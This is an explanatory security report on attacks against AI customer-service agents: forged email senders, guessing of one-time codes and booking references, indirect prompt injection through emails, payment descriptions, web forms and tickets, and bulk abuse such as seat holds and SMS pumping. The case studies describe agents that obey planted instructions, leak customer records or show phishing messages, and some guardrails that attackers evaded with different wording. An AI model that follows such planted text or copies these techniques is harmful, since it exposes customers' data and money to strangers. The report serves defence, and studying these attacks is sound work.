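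ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent. AppOmni points out that customers can still build equally powerful agents, or connections that link accounts with as little verification. It recommends switching off unused agents and asking for a second factor before linking an account.

The company had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. This is only moderately reassuring because Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether an impostor started the chat. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unusual network address in the transaction logs or a new administrator with an outside email address. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, called the flaw the most severe AI-driven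 vulnerability found to date. That may have been a fair judgment of what an attacker could have done, though there are no known victims.

### Forged senders and addresses with two readings

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty platform Intigriti, looked for similar weaknesses in live customer-service agents. In a few weekends, his reports earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws to them. He presented the results at DEF CON in August 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the methods but doesn't name the affected companies or give the number of failed attempts. The payments show that companies accepted such flaws as real, but not how common they are.

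Several of the attacks worked because the agent assumed that an email came from the address in its "From" line, which the sender fills in and can forge. Some agents looked up the account for that address and carried out the request, so an attacker could ask for a customer's billing details in the customer's name. The reply would normally go to the customer, but the attacker could add a second recipient to the original email, and some agents copied that recipient on their reply.

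Mail systems have standard checks that catch many forged senders, and an agent should refuse account requests that fail them. But even a genuine email may not reflect what the account holder wants. Suppose a customer has an out-of-office reply on. The attacker sends the customer a message that appears to come from the company's support address, with an instruction in the subject line. The customer's mail server replies automatically and repeats the subject. The agent then receives an authentic email from the customer that contains the attacker's instruction.

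A safer design treats email as an anonymous session. The agent can answer general questions by email. For anything that involves an account, it sends a link to the address on file and waits for the customer to log in and confirm, which an out-of-office reply can't do.

The standard checks also fail when an email lists more than one sender and two programs read different addresses. In one of De Ceukelaire's attacks, the mail system verified the attacker's address, the agent looked up the victim's, and the reply went back to the attacker.

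Another attack needed no forged sender. Email standards allow an address to contain a comment, which mail servers ignore during delivery. The attacker gives his own address with the victim's in a comment, and can prove that he controls the mailbox. The agent then puts the whole address, including the comment, into a request to the customer database. The database software treats the comment as a second address and returns the victim's profile.

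To prevent this, the operator's software can convert each address to one standard form as it arrives and reject emails with several senders. After verification, it should look up the customer by an internal ID, as Salesforce's example agent does, instead of reusing text the customer typed. It should also keep the values in a database request separate from the request itself, as parameterised queries do.

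### How many guesses a one-time code allows

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker with three guesses has three chances in a million. One agent that De Ceukelaire tested stopped him after several wrong codes. But when he added a comment to the email address, the counter treated it as a new address and allowed him three more guesses at a code for the same account.

Issuing a new code for every attempt helps less than Ayoub and De Ceukelaire suggest when they write that it makes this trick futile. Half a million different guesses at one fixed code succeed 50% of the time, compared with about 39% if the code changes with each guess. With changing codes, the customer would also receive half a million emails, which are probably the better protection. The limit on attempts matters most, and it has to apply to the account rather than to the address as typed.

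The limit on attempts also has to apply across channels. If the chat agent blocks someone after a few wrong answers but the phone line keeps a separate count, the attacker can keep guessing by phone. An operator can prevent this with a single counter for each account, shared by chat, email and phone, that does not reset when the caller hangs up. But a stranger can then lock out the real customer by guessing wrong on purpose, so the customer needs another way in, such as a device the company already recognises.

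A company's support address often receives password reset codes for the company's accounts on other services, such as social media. If an agent reads that mailbox, an attacker can send it harmless-looking instructions, apparently from the social network, for handling the network's next email. The attacker then requests a real password reset, and the agent passes on the code. Operators can register such accounts to a mailbox that no agent reads, and stop the agent from contacting web addresses chosen by strangers.

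### Forged approvals, poisoned help pages and the human reviewer

Email replies usually quote earlier messages, and the sender can edit the quoted text. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire give the example of a customer's email with a fabricated quotation in which support staff approve a $4,200 refund. The support software displays the quoted lines as a separate message from the company, and the agent treats them as permission to pay.

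Varda's attacker did much the same with a payment record, and the remedy is similar. The company should log each approval in its own system, linked to the employee who gave it, and the refund tool should check for that entry before it pays. The software can also assemble the conversation from stored messages instead of quoted text.

An attacker can impersonate the company as well as a customer. Many agents take their answers from a searchable copy of the company's website, which a program called a crawler updates regularly. In one test, De Ceukelaire posted a comment in the customer forum about a promotional code that did not exist. The crawler didn't distinguish forum comments from official help pages, so after the next update, an agent could find the comment when a customer asked about discounts and cite it like any other company source.

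He made another version of this attack more persistent by registering a username that put his profile page at a web address crawlers fetch automatically. The page's text then entered the agent's sources at every update. It contained instructions that would take effect when a customer typed a particular phrase.

Operators can avoid both problems by copying only pages their staff write and reserving usernames that match system addresses. A false promotional code should also fail at checkout. A false refund policy could be more expensive, because an honest customer who relied on it would be in much the same position as Jake Moffatt was with Air Canada.

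Some companies ask an employee to approve the agent's work before it takes effect. This check is much less useful if the employee doesn't see the same content as the model. An email can contain a formatted version and a plain-text version that don't match, so the employee may see an ordinary question about a password while the model receives an instruction from the attacker. Invisible text has the same effect, as does an image on the attacker's server, which can return one picture to a person and another to the agent.

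The operator can fix this by saving one copy of each message, including any images, and giving that copy to both the employee and the model. The employee also needs to see the exact action the agent proposes, including the amount and recipient of a refund, because a polite draft reply reveals little about either.

### A booking reference and a surname

Travel companies often accept much weaker evidence of identity than a one-time code. On many airline websites, anyone with a booking reference and the passenger's surname can open the booking.

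In 2016, security researchers Karsten Nohl and Nemanja Nikodijevic described the risks of this practice, from tracking travellers to stealing flights, in *Where in the World Is Carmen Sandiego?*, a talk at a hacker congress in Germany. Three reservation systems (Amadeus, Sabre and Travelport) handled more than 90% of flight bookings at the time, according to *Legacy booking systems disclose travelers’ private information* (2016), from Nohl's firm, SRLabs. These systems used the six-character booking reference like a password, even though airlines printed it on boarding passes and luggage tags.

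The references were also easy to guess. The systems' rules for choosing them allowed fewer than about 380 million possibilities, and two of the three systems issued them in sequence, which narrowed the search further. Many websites allowed thousands of guesses from one network address. Fortune (2016) reported that the researchers could find matching references within hours, starting with only a surname. An intruder could then read contact details and often passport information, redirect frequent flyer miles, or change the flight.

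SRLabs called for limits on guessing in the short term, then proper authentication, with at least a password that travellers can change. Amadeus later added protection against automated guessing, but SecurityWeek reported that only airlines that let Amadeus manage their booking system received it. The others had to build their own, and many apparently had not.

Limits on guessing don't help when the attacker already has a boarding pass. In *Your Boarding Pass Is a Skeleton Key. Frontier Airlines Doesn't Care*, the pseudonymous researcher BobDaHacker (2026) reports that the system behind the American airline's mobile app gave anyone with a booking reference and surname full passport numbers, home addresses, dates of birth and most payment card details, except the middle digits and security code. The barcode on a boarding pass contains both the reference and the surname, so a traveller who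 posts a photo with only the printed text covered still reveals them.

Frontier fixed a separate flaw that had allowed lookups by reference alone. According to BobDaHacker, the larger leak was still open on 16 June 2026, 105 days after the first report.

Officials have begun to treat giving access to a booking with only a reference and surname as a vulnerability. In April 2026, CISA's *ICSA-26-113-04* (2026) warned that flaws in the booking system of the Indian airline SpiceJet could disclose sensitive information. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6376* (2026) describes one flaw that lets anyone with a reference and surname see the full booking details. It classifies this as "missing authentication for critical function", which means it does not count the reference and surname as proof of identity.

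Airlines have reasons to keep accepting a booking reference and surname as identification. Employers, relatives and travel agents book for other people, and many passengers have no account with the airline. These two details are probably enough for checking a departure time, but they are not enough for showing a passport number, paying a refund or changing the contact details.

Contact details need care because other identity checks depend on them. Researchers attacking the Israeli airline El Al logged in to its customer portal with a booking reference and a name, and could then replace the customer's email address and phone number. Safety Detectives' *Major Security Breach Discovered Affecting Nearly Half of All Airline Travelers Worldwide* notes that an attacker could use the new details to cancel or change a flight through customer service. A one-time code sent to the address on file offers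 no protection if a stranger can first change that address, so a booking agent should require a code sent to the old address before it accepts a new one.

A chatbot that asks for a reference and surname has the same weakness as the website. The weakness is worse if the chatbot allows more guesses or if its tools return details that the website hides.

### What changes on the phone

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found three common checks on automated phone lines: matching the caller's number to the one on file, asking security questions, and emailing a code that the caller must read back. Matching the number is the weakest check because callers can fake the number displayed. An operator can reasonably use the number to find the likely customer record, but should then ask for proof of identity.

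Security questions are often easy to guess. The last four digits of an American social security number have only 10,000 possible values, and De Ceukelaire once took over an account by trying them. If a phone line allows three guesses per call and does not track guesses across calls, an attacker will need about 1,700 calls on average. Software can make these calls. Zhang's *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, also presented at DEF CON in 2026, describes an open-source tool that phones voice agents, speaks attack scenarios aloud and analyses the replies.

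Voice agents are fairly good at resisting a caller who just demands access. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents for a fictional bank with 3,300 calls from simulated callers. The agents had to verify the last four digits of a card, the caller's name, and an address or phone number. They handled all 33 calls correctly when the caller tried to use a branch manager's authority to skip this check, 32 of 33 when the caller attempted a spoken prompt injection, and 29 of 33 when the caller claimed that the bank had already verified them.

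A similar claim worked in writing against a test agent for a telecom company, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the attacker posed as an internal billing specialist and said another system had already confirmed the customer's identity. The agent disclosed the customer's email address, phone number and postal address. This single example doesn't show how often the claim works. The customer lookup should have required a verification record from the company's own software.

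The voice agents at the fictional bank did much worse at protecting verification details. When callers tried to find out which of their answers was wrong, the agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly. An agent could refuse to act on the account and still tell the caller which answer to correct.

Such a hint can save an attacker many guesses. Suppose a caller has to give the last four digits of a social security number and a postcode, and the attacker knows that the customer lives in a city with 50 postcodes. There are 500,000 combinations, and if the agent only says that verification failed, the attacker may have to try them all. If the agent says which answer was wrong, the attacker can search for both at once and needs at most 10,000 guesses.

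Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, whose platform ran the tests, and a language model graded the calls with no human judgments to check its grades against. Most of the agents also ran on small or older models, and a stronger model might reveal less. But the operator doesn't have to rely on the model to withhold information if the software compares all the answers and gives the model only a pass or fail result.

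*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026), an experiment with voice agents for banking, IT support and logistics, supports this design. When the seven voice models tested could read customer records directly, an automated attacker got past authentication in 9% to 18% of attempts, depending on the model, and human callers succeeded more often. The automated attacker's success rate fell to zero for all seven when the models could only send queries to the database and see the results.

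The zero result doesn't cover an attacker who knows or guesses the right answers, since the software would accept those answers from anyone. The restriction also did not stop callers from doing things that even a verified customer should not be able to do, such as getting around a daily transfer limit. These attacks still succeeded in 3% to 15% of attempts, so the software has to enforce those limits too.

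## Planted instructions: Zenity's customer-service agent and bunq's banking assistant

Even when an agent has correctly identified its customer, attackers can manipulate it through text the customer didn't write, such as an email, a payment description or a note on a booking. Two security firms have demonstrated this attack, known as indirect prompt injection. Zenity attacked an email agent that anyone could use, and Blue41 attacked a banking assistant behind a login. Both firms sell protection for AI agents, and neither gives a success rate for its attack.

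### An inbox that anyone could write to

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Clients emailed their requests to an inbox. The agent looked up each client's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed them the request with the relevant background, all without human involvement.

Zenity did not test McKinsey's own agent. It built a simplified copy, which Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes. The copy had

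- a trigger that started the agent whenever an email arrived;
- a file listing which employee looked after which customer;
- a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce;
- a tool for sending email.

Customers used the inbox, so it had to accept mail from strangers, and anyone who knew the address could trigger the agent. Zenity's researchers sent emails that told the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, and then to list its tools. The agent did both. Its list included an internal Copilot Studio search tool that the researchers had not added.

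They then used these names to ask for the data. One email got them the whole customer file. The file had only about ten rows in the copy, but Zenity Labs estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. Another email made the agent fetch the Salesforce records and send back dozens of them, as many as would fit in one message. Nobody at the company would have had to open an email, click a link or approve anything. The records came from a Salesforce test environment, according to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025).

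The agent's job was to forward requests to colleagues, so it didn't need to email outside addresses. If the email tool had accepted only staff addresses, the records would have stayed inside the company whatever the model did. The Salesforce tool was also too broad, because each request concerned one customer but the tool could read every customer's records, much like the reservation tool in Tenable's travel agent.

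Zenity recommends listing the exact email addresses allowed to trigger an agent. This could work for a consultancy with a known set of clients, provided its mail system rejects forged senders. A hotel or an airline can't do this because it wants to hear from people it doesn't know yet.

Zenity classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrived in an email. But the sender was also the agent's user, so in practice the attack was very close to typing the same instructions into a public chat window. Either way, a stranger can use the operator's access to its customer data.

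### The scan and the fix

Zenity presented the attack at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2025. *Pwn the Enterprise*, its summary of the talks, reports that a scan with Zenity's own tool found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet.

Mitchell reports that Zenity found 3,500 agents that "remain wide open to similar prompt injections", but the summary doesn't specify how many could read private data or send email. Some may have had access to little more than a company's opening hours. Microsoft (2026) provides some evidence that risky configurations are common, though it gives no figures. Its list of ten mistakes seen in real deployments includes agents without authentication and agents that let the model choose who receives an email.

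Zenity reported the attack to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. Office 365 for IT Pros is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, but its article *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) took this one seriously because Microsoft had. The bounty is good evidence that the attack worked, but not that any company lost data this way. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, which draws on a public database of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an exercise.

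Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that recognised the malicious emails. Zenity warned that attackers could get past it with different wording.

A later case supports that warning. In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, disclosed that text in the comments field of a SharePoint form could make a Copilot Studio agent email out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the data still got out. Microsoft patched this flaw too and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10.

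### A check between the model and its tools

Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who carried out Zenity's attack, said at Black Hat that agents often have one filter on what they read and another on what they write. "But there's no filter between the LLM and its tools," he added (Wagenseil, 2025, *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*). In his demonstration, the harm came from two tool calls, one to fetch the records and one to email them. A filter that inspects only the agent's chat replies could miss both.

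A month later, Microsoft released a preview of a check that runs before the agent acts. Copilot Studio sends the agent's planned tool calls to a separate security system, such as Microsoft Defender, along with the tools' inputs and the conversation so far. The security system can approve or block the plan. If it doesn't respond within one second, the agent goes ahead.

This default keeps customer service running when the security system is slow or down. It is reasonable for looking up opening hours but a poor choice for emailing customer records, where a delay would do less harm than a leak. Administrators of two different Microsoft products also have to work together to set up Defender's version of the check, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*.

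In January 2026 Microsoft described a scenario in which Defender handles an attack very similar to Zenity's. A finance agent processes everything that arrives in an invoice mailbox, and a stranger's email contains hidden instructions to search the company's files and send back the results. Defender blocks the search before it runs. Microsoft doesn't say how often Defender catches such attacks or how often it blocks honest customers.

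Defender still depends on recognising malicious tool calls. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury calls such guardrails soft, because attackers can find ways around them, and recommends hard boundaries instead. A rule that the email tool can send only to staff is a hard boundary, since it works without recognising an attack. Zenity sells runtime checks for Copilot Studio agents, so it profits when operators worry about this gap, but operators can restrict a tool's recipients without buying anything.

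### Two cents to a bank customer

Bunq is a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. Its app includes an AI assistant that answers logged-in customers' questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how their company, Blue41, attacked it:

1. The attacker transfers €0.02 to the target and puts instructions to the model in the payment's description.
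2. The target logs in and asks the assistant for her recent transactions.
3. The bank's software fetches them, including the attacker's payment, and passes them to the model.
4. The model follows the instructions and shows her a message, apparently from the bank, asking her to authenticate again.

The message was a phishing attempt. It appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention her real transactions, which made it much more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. Blue41 ran the attack in a controlled demonstration and reports no victims.

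The controls that would have protected Tenable's reservations or Zenity's customer records would not have helped bunq's customer. She had logged in, the assistant showed only her own account, and the two-cent payment was one of her transactions, but an attacker had written part of her data.

Bunq also had guardrails, but the description contained none of the usual signs of an injection, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Blue41 found that the description, read on its own, was hard to tell from ordinary payment text.

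The remedies Blue41 discussed with bunq included giving the assistant fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links in its answers and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. Leaving out payment descriptions has a drawback, because customers often need them to recognise a payment. Restricting links seems more practical, because a bank knows which web addresses its assistant might need to show. Blue41 says it and bunq confirmed that the changes solved the problem. Blue41 sells such monitoring, which builds a profile of an assistant's normal behaviour and reports departures from it.

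A test at another bank makes Blue41's account more credible. In July 2026, researchers at Positive Security tested the new assistant at their company's bank, which they don't name. Their *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports that instructions and code in two one-cent payments could make the assistant add the code to the web page, where it ran in the customer's logged-in session. The Eurostar and Lenovo chatbots had the same HTML flaw, but here the attacker could deliver the code to a chosen customer by bank transfer. Payment references can't contain the characters that mark HTML, so the attack used a substitute spelling that the model converted back.

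In the researchers' video of the bank-transfer attack, the customer's question repeats some of the planted instructions, so they did not fully show that an innocent question would trigger the attack. The bank at first thought users could exploit the flaw only against themselves. It fixed the flaw two days after the report, apparently by escaping the assistant's output.

### What the login changes

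In Zenity's test, the attacker was the agent's user, and the victims were the operator and the customers in its database. In Blue41's test, the attacker never used the assistant directly, and the victim was the person using it. The bank's login limited the damage to one customer at a time, whereas a single email to Zenity's agent exposed dozens of customers.

The login also made the attack harder to develop. Zenity's researchers received an answer to every email, so they could learn about the agent's tools from one message and use them in the next. An attacker who sends two cents to a bunq customer can't see the assistant's reply and has to wait until the customer asks a suitable question. Each attempt also leaves a record of a payment from a bank account, and banks have to check who opens an account. An attacker could get around part of this by opening an account at the same bank and practising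 on it.

Asking the user to confirm actions, which is useless when the user is the attacker, works much better against planted instructions. A bank customer who sees an unexpected transfer to an unknown account has good reason to refuse it, as long as the bank's software produces the confirmation screen and the model can't write its text.

### Text that waits for a privileged reader

An attacker can also combine the two situations by writing without a login and waiting for an employee's agent to read the text. Suppose a guest books a room at Coral Cloud online and types an instruction into the "special requests" field. Two weeks later, a receptionist asks her assistant to summarise the next day's arrivals. The assistant reads the field with the receptionist's access rights, which probably cover every guest. The attacker could just as well put the instruction in a review, a support ticket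 or the name on a booking.

Researchers have demonstrated this several times on Salesforce, which lets companies put a form on their website that turns visitors' enquiries into sales leads. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how the security company Noma placed instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent collected other customer data and put it into the web address of an image, and the request for that image carried the data to Noma's server. Salesforce had a list of approved web domains to prevent this, but one of them had expired and anyone could buy it. Salesforce recovered the domain and, in September 2025, began blocking its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

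Seven months later, Capsule used the same kind of form to make an Agentforce agent send out leads by email. CSO Online reports that one form entry was enough to extract many records. Salesforce called the leak "configuration-specific" because operators could have required an employee to confirm the email. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. That is true if employees have to approve everything, but emails of customer data to unknown addresses are rare enough to justify asking an employee to confirm them. Salesforce has since made confirmation the default for agents' email actions, according to the news site Claw Times.

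Planted text can change records as well as leak them. In another of Zenity's demonstrations, text from a public support form made Salesforce's Einstein assistant replace the email addresses of all the company's contacts with ones the attacker controlled. *Pwn the Enterprise* mentions only that the attacker could then intercept the company's mail to its customers. One-time codes would also go to the new addresses, so an attacker could use the form to get past an identity check in a different system.

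Some agents can pass a planted instruction on to others. AppOmni's Aaron Costello tested this on ServiceNow, using an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. He wrote instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent called on a second agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's. Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. ServiceNow said its agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for powerful tools and keeping agents that read tickets in separate teams from agents that can change records.

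Costello needed a basic account, but many companies let outsiders create tickets. Cato Networks (2025) describes a similar attack on Atlassian's service desk software, in which an outsider submits a ticket containing instructions and an employee's AI tool carries them out.

David C's rule of thumb, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, would stop all of these attacks. While the receptionist's assistant read the special requests, it could summarise them but not open other guests' records or send email. The rule is hard to apply when a task requires the assistant to read strangers' text and then use the receptionist's privileges, such as emailing every guest who asked for a late check-out.

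Operators also have to consider what their public chatbot can write. If the chatbot opens a support ticket and an employee's agent later reads it, a stranger's words reach a model with much broader access. This can happen even when opening tickets is all the chatbot can do and it can't read or change any existing record.

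## Valid requests in bulk: held seats, text-message charges and free computing

A stranger can also harm an operator by repeating ordinary requests, without tricking the model or impersonating anyone. Customers ask chatbots long questions, request codes by text message, and hold seats while they look for a credit card. Each request costs the operator something, and a script can repeat it thousands of times. Attackers have held seats and run up text-message bills through ordinary websites and APIs for years, but there is little evidence so far that they do either through language-model agents. Free use of a company's model is a newer problem that began with chatbots.

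### Seats that nobody buys

OWASP's *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory* describes an attacker who uses up limited stock without completing a purchase, for instance by reserving hotel rooms, restaurant tables or flight seats. This differs from ticket scalping, where the scalper buys the tickets.

Airline websites are exposed because they usually reserve a chosen seat for a while before the passenger has to pay. The hold lasts from 30 minutes to several hours on sites run by the reservation company Amadeus, according to *When Features Gets Exploited*, by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues at Amadeus. In May 2022 attackers used such holds to block seats on one flight of an unnamed airline. They mostly reserved seats for groups of six and renewed each hold as soon as it expired.

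Amadeus limited bookings to four passengers, and the attackers switched to groups of four. Amadeus then blocked them by browser fingerprint, a combination of details such as screen size, language and operating system. The attackers took an average of 5.3 hours to change their fingerprint after each new rule, and they continued until two days before departure. The paper cites the quick changes to suggest that the bots probably used AI, but a person could also edit a script in 5.3 hours.

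The paper doesn't establish what these attackers wanted. Some attackers want to drive away a competitor's customers, others hope to force the fare down before they buy, and some may just want a better seat. In December 2024, someone repeatedly held seats at another airline using the same few passenger names in different orders, with occasional misspellings. The repeated names exposed the attack. Chiapponi and colleagues think a person was typing them by hand, which bot detection would not catch.

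Free cancellation lets an attacker do more damage. Barracuda (2023) relays a hypothetical case from OWASP's list of API risks in which an attacker books 90% of a flight's seats, then cancels them all just before departure, when the airline has little time to resell them.

### How few requests it takes

Suppose a flight has 180 unsold seats, and the airline lets anyone hold up to nine of them for 15 minutes. An attacker needs 180 ÷ 9 = 20 holds to take the whole flight off sale. Each hold needs renewing four times an hour, so the attack takes 80 requests an hour. For *S* seats, groups of *g* and a hold of *t* minutes, the number of requests per hour is

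(*S* ÷ *g*, rounded up) × 60 ÷ *t*

| Length of hold | Largest group | Holds needed | Requests per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 20 | 80 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 45 | 180 |
| 15 minutes | 1 | 180 | 720 |
| 30 minutes | 9 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 hours | 9 | 20 | about 7 |

Even 180 requests an hour is only three a minute, too few to stand out on a busy website. On a nearly full flight with 30 seats left, the attacker needs only four holds and 16 requests an hour.

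Limiting each device to one hold at a time would have made the attackers' work harder in the Amadeus case without stopping it. To keep 20 holds at once, an attacker would need 20 devices, or one computer that can pass for 20, and these attackers routinely changed their fingerprints and network addresses.

A limit per flight works better because it doesn't depend on telling visitors apart. The airline could allow unpaid holds on only 18 of the 180 seats at any time, and assign the rest only when a payment goes through. Two holds would use up the 18 seats, but the other 162 would stay on sale. While the attack lasted, honest customers would have to pay immediately, and some would lose a seat while entering their card details.

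A deposit makes the attack expensive. At $10 a seat, credited towards the fare but forfeited if the hold expires, blocking the whole flight would cost 720 × $10 = $7,200 an hour. Attackers using stolen cards would not pay this themselves, but they would need a steady supply of working cards.

### When a chatbot can place the holds

A chat agent that can hold seats for anonymous visitors gives the attacker a second way to hold the same seats. On the website, the airline can inspect the visitor's browser. But the agent's holds all come from one service account, so the booking API can't distinguish between visitors unless the operator's software passes on their details.

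This undermines a per-caller limit. If the API applies the limit to the agent, one attacker can use it up and prevent every other chat customer from holding a seat. If the operator exempts the agent, the attacker has no limit. One message may also ask for several holds, so limiting messages doesn't restrict how many seats an attacker can hold. When requests come by email or phone, the operator also has no browser to fingerprint.

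The software behind the tool should therefore attach a session identifier that the visitor can't change, and the booking service should count unpaid holds from every channel, both by session and by flight. The count by flight matters more because an attacker can easily start a new anonymous session, just as they can when retrying a failed injection.

No case of seat-holding through a language-model agent is publicly known. Attackers may have had little reason to try it, because a script that calls the website directly is faster than a conversation. That could change if an airline tightened the limits on its website and forgot to do the same for its chatbot.

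### Text messages that pay the attacker

Twilio's *What is SMS Pumping Fraud?* explains how criminals profit from a form that sends a text message. They enter phone numbers belonging to a particular mobile operator. The company that sends the messages pays for them, and the operator receives a fee for each one it delivers and shares the money with the criminals. Some small operators are complicit, while others accept the extra traffic without asking where it comes from.

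Prelude, which sells protection against this fraud, classed 11.83% of 205 million verification requests in 2025 as fraudulent and says blocking them saved $3.26 million. That is about 13 cents a message, so a script that triggers 10,000 messages would cost the company sending them about $1,300.

In December 2022, according to Chiapponi and colleagues, attackers bought a few airline tickets with stolen credit cards and had the boarding passes sent repeatedly by text message to numbers in 42 countries. The airline's site did not limit messages per booking. Messages to Uzbekistan rose about 1,600-fold, but the total number of boarding passes sent rose by only about 25%. The airline's only relevant alarm, on total requests, went off late, and the attack ended when the airline removed the text-message option. An alarm for each country would probably have caught the attack much sooner.

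An agent that verifies customers by one-time code is similarly exposed, because it has to send the code before it knows who is asking. If it sends codes only to the number on file, as it should for security anyway, a stranger can't name a new number for each message. But an attacker can still make a booking with their own number and keep requesting codes or confirmations, so the software that sends the messages should also limit them per booking and per country. Sending codes by email avoids text-message charges.

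Limits per account are less effective against bots that switch accounts. Huh, Shin and colleagues, in *Preventing Artificially Inflated SMS Attacks through Large-Scale Traffic Inspection*, studied 9.4 million requests for text messages at Samsung and found that the bots made a few requests before switching to another account, phone number or device. Their detector therefore also uses country-wide data, for instance by counting how many different numbers with the same opening digits have appeared in the past 24 hours. It caught about 90% of the fraudulent requests.

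These cases all come from ordinary websites and apps. The closest documented case with a language-model agent involves phone calls. In *Fraud on my account*, a July 2026 post on the support forum of voice-agent company Retell AI, a customer reports that someone triggered a sales agent to call the same few Philippine numbers repeatedly, often seconds apart, and asks for a refund of roughly $1,528. The post doesn't explain how the calls started, but the agent's name included "webpage sales", and Optimize Smart describes a likely route. If a voice agent calls every number that visitors enter in a web form, an attacker can enter numbers that earn money from incoming calls.

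The forum post is one customer's account and doesn't include a finding from Retell AI. The customer had no need to call abroad and asked for a block on calls outside the United States and Canada. Such a block would have prevented these charges, whatever triggered the calls.

### Coding help from the burrito shop

Chris White got Python code out of a car dealer's chatbot in 2023 just by asking for it. In 2026 the same misuse became a joke on social media, with the restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, as the main example. Chipotle told the trade magazine CIO.com that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. The magazine's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) could not confirm the post, but it did reproduce the misuse on Amazon's customer-service bot, which people had asked for a short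 program and a spaghetti recipe.

Chipotle's denial became harder to believe in June. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that a developer named Maksim Soltan had worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server. Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to a coding program and released it as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle soon changed its product to prevent this. The original screenshot may still have been fake, but Pepper would have been useless in a coding program if it couldn't write code.

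Some bots comply only after a mild jailbreak. At a conference in Prague, Chema Alonso of the internet company Cloudflare asked a comics shop's chatbot for code, and it refused. According to Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, it complied once he tied the request to choosing a comic. Alonso also showed how someone could offer such a bot to other people as a general-purpose AI service.

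Lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo thought using a public chatbot this way was unlikely to count as criminal hacking, and one compared it to taking too many free cheese samples. Another saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's instructions for doing the same to other companies' bots.

### What free computing costs

CIO.com's article is also the source of a widely repeated estimate that a coding session costs ten times as much as a normal one. Nik Kale, of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told the magazine that an ordinary question takes 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request more than 2,000.

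Kale offers no measurements, and the numbers seem to leave out the system prompt and tool descriptions that the software sends with each message. If these add 3,000 tokens to each session, the totals are about 3,250 and 5,000, so the coding session uses only about one and a half times as many tokens as the other. The difference in cost would be somewhat larger, because providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

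The bill depends heavily on the multiplier. If 5% of sessions cost ten times the normal amount, they raise the total by 45%, but if they cost one and a half times the normal amount, they raise it by only 2.5%. The 5% is also a guess. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner doubts that the misuse will "break the bank", since most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group wonders why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers.

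That advice seems right for people who want help with homework, but it is riskier when someone automates requests to run up the bill, an attack known as denial of wallet. The blog post *Let's burn some Tokens!* points out that a script could do this by repeatedly asking questions any customer might ask, such as for product comparisons.

Long conversations are especially expensive because the software resends the history with every message. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the model processes 500 tokens in the first exchange, 1,000 in the second, and 500 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 in total after *n* exchanges. Ten exchanges use 27,500 tokens, and a hundred use about 2.5 million, or 92 times as many. Some providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the cost.

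Limiting the length of each conversation helps even if the attacker keeps starting new ones. Five conversations of 20 exchanges use 525,000 tokens, about a fifth as many as one conversation of 100 exchanges. A ceiling on total spending protects the budget completely, but an attacker who reaches it shuts off the chatbot for everyone.

### Honest customers and their assistants

All these limits also affect legitimate customers. When Amadeus capped bookings at four passengers, a family of five had to split its booking. CAPTCHAs take up customers' time, and attackers can pay a service to solve them. Samsung's detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% to 0.2% of legitimate requests, but at that rate a company with a million legitimate requests a month would withhold 1,000 to 2,000 codes from customers who need them.

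Unusual behaviour can also have an innocent explanation. The travel blog View from the Wing discussed an American Airlines customer who was penalised for making 45 bookings in 41 hours, apparently to find out how many seats were free. One reader pointed out that the customer could not have learned this from the seat map, because some passengers have a ticket but no assigned seat.

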